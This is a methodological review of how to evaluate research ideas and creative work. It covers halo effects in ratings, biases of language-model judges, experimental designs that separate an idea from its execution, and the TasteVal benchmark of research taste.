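Each reviewer in the NeurIPS experiments gave a single overall score, so the experiments can't show whether reviewers agree more about a paper's question or about how well it was answered. Separate scores would help only if raters could judge the two independently. The halo effect, in which a general impression or an opinion about one quality influences ratings of other qualities, could prevent this. For example, a reader who enjoys a clear, careful paper on birdsong may rate its question too highly.

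A simple check is to correlate the scales. The Chicago art judges' ratings overlapped heavily across scales. In Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness correlated between 0.83 and 0.89 for the experts and between 0.64 and 0.74 for the online raters. The researchers then analyzed only the creativity ratings because the other scales added little.

A halo effect would produce such correlations, but they could also have other causes. People who find good questions may also be good at answering them. In the story study, the experts rated the models' stories lower than the human stories on every scale, and that gap alone would make the scales correlate. Calculating the correlations separately for human and model stories would remove the effect of that gap.

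A better check uses different raters for each scale. Suppose framing and execution correlate 0.80 when the same people rate both, but 0.40 when one panel rates framing and an equally reliable panel rates execution. Much of the original correlation then came from raters letting their impression of one quality affect their rating of the other. Some of this halo effect may remain in the 0.40, because both panels read the full text.

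To check whether a paper's execution affects how people rate its question, the evaluator can use three panels. The first rates each question from a one-line summary, the second reads the full papers and rates their questions, and the third reads the full papers and rates the execution. If the second panel's ratings match the third's more closely than they match the first's, execution is probably influencing how people see the question. The summaries have to be written carefully, because a summary can make a vague question seem more precise than it was, and may leave out the reason a question was worth asking.

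None of the rating studies above ran this test. Shin and colleagues' raters had a task close to the first panel's, since they judged reframed design problems that all followed the same sentence pattern and came without finished designs. The lack of finished designs also meant that nobody could measure how much execution would have changed the ratings. In a related approach, experts review an idea both before and after someone carries it out.

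In the Torrance Test for Creative Writing, all four stories in a group had the same one-sentence plot, yet the *New Yorker* stories passed the test for originality of theme 75% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for the models' stories. Good prose might have made a familiar premise seem fresh to raters, which would be a halo effect. But the *New Yorker* themes might also have been more original, since a one-sentence plot leaves a writer plenty of room to find an original theme.

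Some researchers tell judges to ignore execution. Jeffries, Zamenopoulos and Green (2017) asked judges of graphic design to rate only creativity, not technical execution or aesthetic appeal, and agreement between the judges (alpha) reached 0.92, well above earlier studies. This high agreement doesn't show that the judges ignored skill. The designers ranged from novices to professionals with 35 years of experience, so judges who were rating skill could have agreed just as well.

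Separating the tasks may be easier than separating the rating scales. *The Scientific Creative Thinking Test*, by Beaty, Cortes and colleagues (2026), has separate parts for generating hypotheses, research questions and experimental designs, so an impressive experiment can't influence the rating of a research question. Elegant wording could still sway a rater, and the test can't show how good a question looks once someone has tried to answer it.

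### Noise or taste?

A rater may differ from the rest of the panel because of a passing mood or a lasting preference. Most studies can't separate the two, because each rater sees each work only once. Cortes and Lawrence call the part of a score specific to one reviewer "subjective", but that part also includes misreadings and hurried judgments.

The most direct way to tell whether raters disagree because of taste or noise is to have the same people rate the same works again a few weeks later. If a rater liked a question more than the panel did, the difference is taste if it recurs and noise if it disappears. Raters may remember their first answers, so there need to be many works or a long gap between the two ratings.

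The NeurIPS chairs asked the people who had handled disputed papers why the two committees disagreed. In 48% of responses, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in the remaining 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some committees had also found a serious problem that the other missed, such as a flawed proof or closely related earlier work. Missing a flawed proof is an error rather than a matter of taste, and more reviewers would make it less likely.

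Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, trained small language models to predict individual experts' verdicts in the Torrance writing data. Their method reached a kappa of 0.36 to 0.43 with the experts, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 for a simpler method. Experts' preferences are not just noise if they can be predicted. But the simpler method also received a number identifying the expert, so the improvement doesn't come from knowing who was judging. There were only three such numbers for ten experts, so each number probably covered several people.

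Averaging is the right response when raters disagree because of noise, but it can hide differences in taste. One birdsong question might get ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5, and another four 3s. Both average 3, though half the panel would eagerly work on the first question and nobody is excited about the second. Reporting the spread along with the average preserves that difference. Having raters discuss their reasons, as some AI safety researchers have done in pairs, can show why they disagree, provided they record their independent ratings first.

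## Using language models as judges and removing the effect of style

A human panel can take weeks to rate a few thousand answers, so many evaluators use a model judge, a language model that rates or compares the answers. Whether its scores match people's depends on how the judge was made, what it is judging, and who wrote the answers.

### Trained judges and general ones

Some judges are models that researchers have trained further on people's originality ratings. The best known, OCSAI, takes an object and a proposed use for it and returns a score from 1 to 5. It was trained on about 27,000 Alternative Uses answers from nine studies, and the project's website, Open Creativity Scoring, reports correlations with human raters of up to 0.81. A similar judge, CLAUS, was trained on 136,621 answers in 12 languages.

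The alternative is to give a general model a rubric. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (2025) told GPT-4 that a creative use should be both novel and effective, and asked for ratings from 10 to 50 to allow finer distinctions than a five-point scale. A general model needs no rated examples and can score a new task with a new rubric, while OCSAI has mainly learned about uses for objects.

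Figures like 0.81 usually come from testing a model on answers that its developers held back from the studies they trained it on. This is easier than testing it on a new study, because the answers concern the same objects and the same raters scored them. On Polish answers, OCSAI's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.42 to 0.72. The German researchers collected 49,391 answers from eight studies and found that OCSAI's scores matched human ratings most closely, followed by GPT-4's and then CLAUS's. CLAUS had been trained on German answers and GPT-4 had no special training for the task, so training on human ratings doesn't guarantee a better judge.

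Judges are also better at comparing systems than at comparing single works. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that their ratings correlate highly with people's when they rank story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. Averaging over many stories cancels much of the error in the individual ratings. A judge is therefore more reliable for deciding which of two models asks better questions than for finding the best question.

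A judge's scores can be checked against outside measures as well as human ratings. *Investigating the Validity Evidence of Automated Scoring Methods for Divergent Thinking Assessments* compared how well scores from five judges and from human raters correlated with such measures for 300 people. General models did as well as the human raters or slightly better, especially when only each person's three best answers counted. But people had written all the answers, as in the German study.

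### What the judges look for

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, examined the standards behind the scores. They asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, the importance of 26 standards that earlier research had found people use when judging creative ideas, and repeated every question 100 times. The standards include rarity, ease of use and artistry, as well as contextual ones such as whether a product has a famous brand or is fashionable.

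On average, the models used 17 of the 26 standards, giving the most weight to novelty and the least to context. That count includes every standard with an average above the scale's midpoint. Only 11 of the printed averages meet the paper's stricter stated rule, which requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above the midpoint. Individual models used between 11 and 20 standards.

A model's ratings may not reflect its stated priorities, so Lyu and colleagues also tested the models on real ideas. They had 293 people produce 1,103 ideas for two workplace problems and for saving water, and three trained raters and the six models scored them. The models' average rating correlated 0.50 with the raters' average, and single models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. Disagreement among the raters limits any judge's correlation with their average to about 0.84. A fairer comparison is with a fourth human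 rater, who should correlate about 0.57 with the panel, or √(0.45 × 0.71), based on the reliabilities that Lyu and colleagues report for one rater (0.45) and for all three (0.71). The models came fairly close to that.

Of the six models, the two with the most standards agreed most with people, and the two with the fewest agreed least. Lyu and colleagues conclude that broader standards make a better judge, but the models differ in many other ways.

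In a third experiment, 1,195 people and the same models rated descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some descriptions had an extra sentence about context, such as the product's brand or popularity. The extra sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale and the models' by 0.01. People responded most to fashionability (0.33) and brand (0.29). The estimated effect on people may be somewhat too high, because the researchers excluded those who couldn't identify the added sentence afterwards.

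Ignoring context can help a judge assess originality, since a question about birdsong is no more original when a famous laboratory asks it. But whether the question is worth two years of work depends partly on what the field needs, and a judge that looks only at the idea may miss that.

The models were GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek V3, ERNIE 3.5-8K, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most are small, cheap models, well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, though Lyu and colleagues call them state-of-the-art. The results may not hold for better judges, and they don't show how any of these judges treats ideas from a language model.

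### Do judges favor machine writing?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers, or those of similar models, too highly. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) tested for it by having OCSAI, CLAUS and GPT-4o score 4,813 suggested uses for a shoe and a fork. The answers came from their earlier comparison of GPT-4o with 81 students, in which two trained raters had scored them without knowing who wrote them.

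The researchers then removed the elaboration and had the judges score only the core idea. For example, a use for a shoe that involves sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake becomes "portable Zen garden". The table shows average originality on a scale of 1 to 5 for the less original and more original halves of the students, split at the median.

| Judge | Version scored | GPT-4o's answers | Less original students | More original students |
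|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Full answer | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| OCSAI | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| GPT-4o | Full answer | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

People placed GPT-4o between the more original and less original halves of the students, while all three model judges placed it first. When the judges saw only the core ideas, all three placed the more original half first, although the difference in OCSAI's ratings narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-4o's average rating of its own answers fell by 1.43 points.

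"Self-preference" may be the wrong name for this. CLAUS is built on a different model and wrote none of the answers, but it also favored GPT-4o's until the detail was removed. A general bias toward elaborate answers would explain both results.

Domanti and colleagues conclude that the bias disappeared, but this depends on how they split the students. They used each judge's own scores to pick out the more original half, which gave that half an advantage. If the two halves count equally, OCSAI gives the students' core ideas about 2.63, still below GPT-4o's 2.77. CLAUS rates the two about the same, and GPT-4o scores the students higher. The split may explain why Arora and colleagues (2025), who compared models with all their students together, found that OCSAI still scored the models' core ideas higher. Domanti and colleagues cite that study as conflicting evidence. People didn't rate the shortened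 answers in either study, so the right order is unclear.

OCSAI's correlation with the human raters was 0.59 for the students' answers but only 0.28 for all answers together. A judge that performs well on human writing can therefore do much worse on a mixed set. Part of the problem was that 94% of the human scores were a 2, which left little variation for a judge to predict.

Rewording answers alters them less than cutting them down. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban gave seven models and 30 people a modified Alternative Uses test. They reworded the models' answers to be less verbose while keeping the ideas, then scored both versions with OCSAI, CLAUS and two measures of semantic distance. They report the gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

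| Median gap between models and people | Original wording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Models' lead in originality | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| Models' deficit in variety | 0.85 | 0.57 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen model score is higher than a randomly chosen human one about 85% of the time at a *d* of 1.46 and about 71% of the time at 0.80. Style therefore accounted for nearly half of the models' lead in originality and about a third of their deficit in variety. The rest of each difference could reflect the ideas themselves or traces of style that the rewording did not remove.

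Hiding an answer's source from the judge does not by itself prevent the bias. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no indication of the source. On a five-point creativity scale, people gave the human stories 3.16 on average and the models' stories 3.27, a difference that was not significant. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the human stories 4.90 on average and every model story a 5, so its scores could not distinguish a good machine story from a bad one. Among the human stories, its creativity ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with people's.

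Llama had not written any of the stories, so this too was a preference for machine writing in general. But the human ratings are a weak standard because each story received about two on average. Most raters were also native Italian speakers who could choose to read the stories in a model's translation, which may have hidden differences in style.

Evaluators should still hide the source, because labels add their own bias. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), labeling a text as human-written raised people's preference for it by 13.7 percentage points and models' preference by 34.3. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues' judges ignored brands.

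Judges may be fairer when the answers leave little room for style. In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues asked four models to write 300 uses for objects such as a paperclip, each in five words with no adjectives. When the same models rated all the answers, they did not favor their own, and their ratings correlated above 0.7 with one another on average. The ratings also matched the intended level of creativity, but the researchers defined that level by the prompt used for each answer, not by human ratings. The study had no human answers, so it can't show whether short answers also remove a preference for models' answers over people's.

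### When separate scores become one

Model judges, like human raters, may fail to score framing separately from execution. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) examines ratings of solutions to engineering problems, such as how to help people with learning impairments retain information. In the study, 72 people with science or engineering degrees rated each solution's originality and three facets of originality: uncommonness (how rare the solution is), remoteness (how far it is from everyday ideas) and cleverness. About half of the raters first saw three example solutions with originality scores of 1, 3 and 5. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, did the same task with and without the examples.

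The examples made the models more accurate. Their correlations with earlier expert ratings of originality rose from 0.60 and 0.67 to 0.74 and 0.76, while the human raters' correlation barely changed (0.44 without examples and 0.47 with them). But the examples also raised the correlations between the models' scores for different facets to as high as 0.99. The human raters' scores for originality and the three facets correlated only between 0.45 and 0.67.

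When two scores correlate at 0.99, the second adds almost no information. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought the examples had improved the judge. Similarly, a judge could match people's overall ratings of research papers while giving nearly the same score for framing as for execution.

The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for all four scores in one reply and a model's later scores can depend on its earlier ones. Tutone and colleagues had the same problem in early trials with 11 qualities and switched to a fresh conversation for each quality. This stops a judge from copying its earlier scores but doesn't rule out a halo effect.

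### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

A high correlation doesn't show whether a judge is good enough to replace a human rater. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in two steps for *CreativityPrism*, a set of eight creativity tasks for language models. They first had three people label a sample of answers for each measure, and kept the measure only if their agreement (kappa) was at least 0.4. They then applied the Alternative Annotator Test, devised by Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror.

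The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining people. Suppose the judge is closer to the others on 40 of 100 answers, the person is closer on 30, and they tie on 30. The judge then does at least as well on 70 answers and the person on 60. The judge wins if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin chosen in advance. Without a margin, a 10-point lead on 100 answers could easily be chance. With a margin of 10 points, which allows for a model's lower cost, the judge wins. The judge passes the test if it wins against more than half of the people, which means at least two out of three.

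Every measure that Hou and colleagues checked in this way passed, but they had selected judges and measures that did. They tried the open model Qwen2.5-72B first, then GPT-4.1, then the average of the two, and finally the judge from the paper that had introduced the task. They dropped measures for which no judge passed. Trying several judges raises the chance that one passes by luck, so the chosen judge should be tested again on new answers.

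The standard also depends on the annotators. If they disagree a lot, a judge can more easily agree with the group as well as one of them does. Hou and colleagues' annotators were computer scientists, not experts in creativity, and they labeled small samples. For most tasks, the samples were models' answers, so passing doesn't show that a judge can fairly compare models with people.

### A procedure for fair scoring

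Suppose an evaluator wants to compare 200 research questions about city noise and birdsong, half from people and half from models. The evidence above suggests the following steps.

1. Rewrite every answer, including the human ones, in the same style and length, using a model that wrote none of them. Cutting an answer to its core idea works for a shoe, but a research question would lose its terms and its standard for an answer, which are part of the framing. A better format is one sentence for the question, one for why it matters, and one for what would count as an answer.
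2. Check that the rewriting kept the idea. Someone who doesn't know the source should compare each pair of versions and mark anything lost, added or made more precise. "Are city birds louder?" could easily become a question about whether individual birds adjust their song, which is a better question than the writer asked. Where a writer gave no standard for an answer, the rewritten version should leave that sentence blank.
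3. Remove names and labels, shuffle the answers, and have the judge score each quality in a separate conversation.
4. Use several judges from different developers and report each one's scores as well as the average, which keeps any bias they share. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the average of six models agreed with people no better than the best single model did. Domanti and colleagues' three judges correlated 0.61 to 0.77 with one another, so they may well have shared a bias.
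5. Have people rate a random sample of the rewritten answers, and keep these ratings out of the choice of judge, rubric and examples. Calculate the judge's correlation with people separately for human and model answers, and also compare its average error on each. A judge could rank the answers perfectly within both groups and still give every model answer an extra point.

The evaluator can also measure how much style still matters by writing 40 of the questions in both a plain and an elaborate version and having the judge score all 80 versions. If the elaborate versions score half a point higher on average, style alone could account for a half-point lead by a model whose answers are still more elaborate.

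## Separating the idea from its execution by experiment

Scoring a paper's idea and its execution on separate scales may not measure them independently, because a rater's impression of one can influence the score for the other (the halo effect). An evaluator can instead give ideas from different sources to comparable people or systems to carry out. Differences in the results should then come mainly from the ideas.

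### The crossed design

In a crossed design, people and models both supply ideas, and each group carries out some ideas from both. For example, an evaluator could collect proposals about birdsong from ecologists and from a model, then assign them at random to other ecologists or to a model, all using the same recordings. Reviewers who don't know who proposed or carried out each study then score the resulting papers out of 10. The averages below are invented.

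| | A person carries it out | A model carries it out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's idea | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| Model's idea | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.25 |
| Average | 5.25 | 4.75 | |

The idea effect is 5.75 − 4.25 = 1.5, and the executor effect is 5.25 − 4.75 = 0.5. An end-to-end comparison, in which people and models each carry out their own ideas, would produce only the 6.0 and 4.0 scores. The gap of 2.0 would be the same if the idea effect were 0.5 and the executor effect 1.5, but a developer would then need to improve the model's data analysis rather than its questions.

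In this example, replacing a person with a model as executor lowers the score by half a point, whoever had the idea. An interaction occurs when the executor's effect depends on whose idea it is. If the model scored 5.0 on its own ideas instead of 4.0, people would score half a point higher than the model when carrying out people's ideas and half a point lower when carrying out the model's. The interaction would be 0.5 − (−0.5), or 1.0. The executor effect would average zero, even though the executor affects the score for both sets of ideas. An interaction like this could arise if a model proposes work that suits its own skills, or leaves out details that only it would fill in correctly.

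In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 propose 50 ways to improve a method for training a model on math problems. When Sonnet wrote the code for its own ideas, 84% of them produced a valid result, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code. On a second problem, the figures were 90% and 78%. GPT-5 may have been worse at implementing ideas in general, or Sonnet's ideas may have been easier for Sonnet to implement. To find out which, the researchers would have needed Sonnet to implement GPT-5's ideas as well.

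A crossed design can require many projects. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, with equal numbers in the four cells, the total is about

N = 31.4 σ² / δ²

where δ is the size of the effect and σ is the standard deviation of scores within a cell. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), experts' overall scores for research proposals had a standard deviation of about 1.25. If finished projects vary as much, the evaluator needs about 22 projects to detect the idea effect of 1.5, but about 196 to detect the executor effect of 0.5. An interaction of 0.5 would take about 784. It is a difference between two differences. Each comes from half the projects, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again.

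The formula assumes that every project has its own idea. If a person and a model carry out the same proposal, the comparison between them becomes more precise because the proposal's quality cancels out. But the two projects still provide only one idea, so carrying out the same ideas repeatedly can't make up for having too few.

### Partial versions

Few experiments have varied the idea and its execution independently. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) did so on a small scale by giving people a chatbot's help with an idea, its elaboration, both or neither. But it measured whether people later remembered what they and the chatbot had each contributed, not how good the results were.

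Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, filled three of the four cells for drawings. They had 27 artists and 26 non-artists imagine pictures based on abstract shapes and draw some of them. The image generator Stable Diffusion then worked from the same shapes, either with one of the people's ideas in its prompt or without. On a combined creativity scale, 255 raters who didn't know where the images came from scored the generator about 0.46 points higher when it had a person's idea. The non-artists' drawings scored 0.09 points higher than the images generated from a person's idea, a difference that was not significant.

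The other prompt contained no specific idea, however, so the gain may have come from having any specific idea, not from having a person's. Rondini and colleagues would have needed a prompt with a model's idea to separate these explanations. Nobody drew a model's ideas by hand either, so the study can't test whether the effect of an idea's source depends on who draws it.

Scoring ideas and execution separately takes less work than exchanging them. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers generated by AI with 41 human papers from two leading journals. Two models trained on publication records rated a summary of each paper's idea, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rated the execution. The human papers scored 2.23 standard deviations higher on ideas and 0.90 higher on execution, and Li attributes about 71% of the quality gap to ideas.

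That percentage matches 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90), so it depends partly on how noisy each score is. The two scores also overlap, because a paper's strategy for establishing cause and effect counts toward both. The models that rated the ideas were trained on where papers were published, and every human paper came from a top journal. The summaries also describe the ideas as they appeared in the finished papers, after the authors had a chance to revise them. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which also relies on ratings, reports that the gap between models' proposals and human papers is mainly in execution. Without an experiment that swaps the ideas, it is hard to say which account is more accurate.

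### Rating ideas before anyone carries them out

The best-known experiment of this kind took place in two stages. In the first, Si and colleagues had 49 researchers in natural language processing each propose a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as reducing bias or improving mathematical reasoning. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals of the same kind on the same topics. For each topic it generated 4,000 short ideas, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them by having the model compare pairs. A model then rewrote all the proposals, including the human ones, in one style.

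On a 10-point scale, 79 expert reviewers gave the system's top-ranked proposals an average of 5.62 for novelty and people's proposals 4.86, a statistically significant difference. The system's proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The people's proposals were probably not their best work, since 37 of the 49 people had thought of their idea on the spot. On average, people ranked their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

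### What happened when people carried the ideas out

In the second stage, described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, by Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing its source. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average, then handed in their code and a short paper of at least four pages. A new group of 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

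The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10 before and after execution. The effectiveness score was a prediction before execution and a judgment of the actual results afterward.

| Score | Human ideas: before | After | Change | AI ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
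| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas on every score and ended behind. They fell significantly more on all four, but the evidence that they ended up worse is weaker. None of the final differences was significant when each idea counted once. Four of the five main differences were significant when each of the 181 reviews counted separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent, so counting each idea once is safer. Confirming a final difference of 0.56 in the overall score would take about 155 projects, or 16,000 hours of work, by the formula above.

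The experiment covered only the part of the crossed design in which people carry out the ideas. It can't show whether models would have done better than people did with the AI ideas, or worse with both kinds.

The two groups of executors seem to have worked about equally well. Reviewers gave their code the same average quality score, 3.58 out of 5, and rated the projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas. People with AI-generated ideas spent less time on them (94 hours compared with 113), though they reported knowing their topics slightly better. A bigger worry is that only 43 of the 66 people who started a project finished it. Almost all the others gave personal reasons, but people may be more likely to drop a project that is going badly. If more of the dropouts had AI-generated ideas, the results may make those ideas look better than they are.

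Reviewers overlooked many problems when they read the proposals. Some assumed the method would work, and one wrote that a project would be "a solid paper" if the experiments succeeded. The finished papers showed weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI idea required a dataset that doesn't exist.

Scores given before execution barely predicted which projects would turn out well. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With so few ideas, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily have gone undetected, but the results don't support choosing projects by reviewers' scores for proposals.

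The fall in novelty scores is puzzling because the core ideas had not changed. Reviewers may have recognized earlier work more easily once they saw the details. Disappointing results may also have made the ideas seem less original (a halo effect). Projects whose effectiveness scores fell further also tended to fall further on novelty, with a correlation of 0.43, but the AI ideas fell on both measures, and that alone would produce some correlation. Showing some reviewers the method and code without the results would help separate these explanations.

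Each "idea" in these studies was also a full proposal, with a problem, a reason for studying it, a method and a step-by-step plan, so the executor received something like a level 3 brief. An AI idea could therefore fail because its method didn't work, even if its question was excellent. To test the question alone, an evaluator could remove the method and plan from each proposal and let the executors design their own.

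### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean could explain some of the drop. Ideas that score unusually high the first time tend to score closer to average the second time, because luck contributed to the first score. Although the researchers assigned ideas at random, the AI ideas that people completed happened to have high first scores, and the human ones had low first scores.

In the first study, the AI ideas led the human ones by an average of 0.38 on expected effectiveness among all 49 ideas in each group, or by 0.47 with the AI ideas that the first author picked by hand. Among the ideas that people carried out, the lead was 1.17. If the extra 0.70 to 0.79 was luck, we would expect it to disappear with new reviewers. The AI ideas' average score fell by 1.83 more than the human ideas' did, so regression to the mean could explain about two-fifths of that difference. It could explain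 up to half of the difference for the overall score, but almost none for novelty, where the lead was about the same in both sets.

The way the system chose its ideas may matter too. Si and colleagues chose the ranking model for how well it could guess which of two conference papers had been accepted, so it may have favored ideas that look good to reviewers on paper. If so, picking the top-ranked of about 200 ideas would raise the first scores more than the final results. The human proposals were not filtered this way. A useful control would be to carry out a random sample of the system's ideas.

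### The rule against changing methods

Executors could change details such as datasets and comparison methods but not the proposed method itself. Without this rule, a skilled researcher might have replaced a poor idea with a better one, and the reviewers would have scored the replacement. Si and colleagues ended one project because the idea was so vague that the executor had to supply the method.

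Real research rarely works this way, though. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) traced how eight research ideas developed, and in each case a specific result or paper prompted the decisive change. A rule that keeps the method fixed therefore tests a first draft of the idea. The rule applied equally to human and AI ideas, so it would help explain why the AI ideas fell further only if they needed more revision. That is plausible, since a person who has run similar experiments can rule out some unworkable plans in advance.

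The changes that executors were allowed to make explain little of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. Executors made an average of 3.1 changes to each AI idea and 2.9 to each human one. The most damaging kind affected six AI ideas, for which executors replaced the planned human evaluation with automatic evaluation to save time and money. A reviewer of one of these projects criticized the substitution. Without those six ideas, the AI ideas' overall score still fell by an average of 2.01, almost the same as when they were included.

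To measure what is lost by applying the rule, an evaluator could give each idea to two executors, one bound by the rule and one free to revise, and log every change. Asking a judge to read the revised proposals would be much cheaper but not a reliable substitute. Li and Chen gave a judge 26 pairs, each containing the version of an idea that its authors had carried out and a rewrite. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs. Some of those ten may have been better, but none of the rewrites had been tested.

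### Newer models and automatic executors

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model by now, so the size of the drop may not be the same for newer models. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by having people carry out a newer model's ideas, which is understandable because it takes thousands of hours.

The closest follow-up, a 2026 study by Si and colleagues, replaced the people with software that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. Sonnet's 50 ideas for training a model on math problems included one that reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the standard method. When Sonnet received the results and proposed further ideas, the best reached 69.4%, slightly above the best result by students on a Stanford course (68.8%). On the second problem, training a small language model quickly, the best AI solution took 19.7 minutes, compared with 2.1 minutes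 for the best human solution.

These comparisons don't isolate the ideas, because people carried out the human ideas. The average scores also leave out ideas that the software failed to run. If the failures are mostly ambitious ideas, a model that proposes simple changes will look better than it should.

Yu and colleagues also used the same automatic executor throughout but changed where the ideas came from. Replacing the executor's own ideas with ideas formed separately changed the results. On two sets of machine-learning tasks, their system's ideas won more head-to-head comparisons than those of the other AI methods. So the source of the ideas affects the quality of the results even when software does all the work.

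### TasteVal

Research taste is skill in choosing problems, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the last two by splitting the work between two roles. The Researcher, the model being tested, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results but may not write code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs each experiment and reports the results without adding advice. Another model checks each request and sends it back if it leaves research decisions to the Coder.

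Jaffe and Sherburn use eight AI research tasks, which they keep secret so that models can't train on them. In an example they published but don't use, the Researcher must choose web pages from a large pool in nine languages to train a small language model. A program scores the trained model on text that the Researcher never sees. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful chip for running AI models.

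Twenty-four experts acted as the Researcher under the same limits and with the same Coder, which wasn't told whether it was working for a person or a model. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a demanding standard because a model's score is the average of six attempts.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed, to reach the same score

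Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 80 after 40 hours, and a model passes 80 after 16 hours. The model's multiplier is 40/16, or 2.5. If another model finishes with 60, a score the expert passed after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The comparison always uses the final score of the weaker attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers, so 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

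A direct comparison with the expert can't measure how far a model scored above the expert's final score or below the expert's first one. The study therefore compares the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, then converts the results into expert units using models that overlap with both.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |
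| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 |
| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert to reach the same results. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and their multipliers vary greatly, but it lies entirely above 1. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Because the result is in units of computing time, forecasters can put it directly into models of AI progress.

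Opus 5.5 had a smaller lead in the final scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how far each attempt improved on a deliberately weak solution, and by the end Opus 5.5 had achieved 1.14 times the improvement of the best expert. On problems where researchers have plenty of computing time, the quality of the final result may matter more than how quickly a model reaches a good one.

Using one Coder for everyone removes most differences in programming skill, but the Coder, Opus 4.8, may interpret requests from other Claude models more accurately than requests from people. The checking model, also Opus 4.8, rejected an average of 5.6 of the experts' requests per attempt and 0.5 of Opus 5.5's. Most of the experts' rejected requests were too vague. Rejections used no computing time, but they may have made the work harder.

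Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether the split holds a model back. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, close to the 0.84 it got with a separate Coder. Repeating the experiment with a Coder from another developer could show whether the Coder favors models from its own family.

### The problem is still given

Every TasteVal task supplies the problem and the measure of success, so TasteVal is at about level 2. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* divides research taste into the strategic skill of choosing which mountain to climb and the tactical skill of choosing how to climb it. TasteVal tests only the tactical skill, and Jaffe and Sherburn say that they don't measure the choice of problems.

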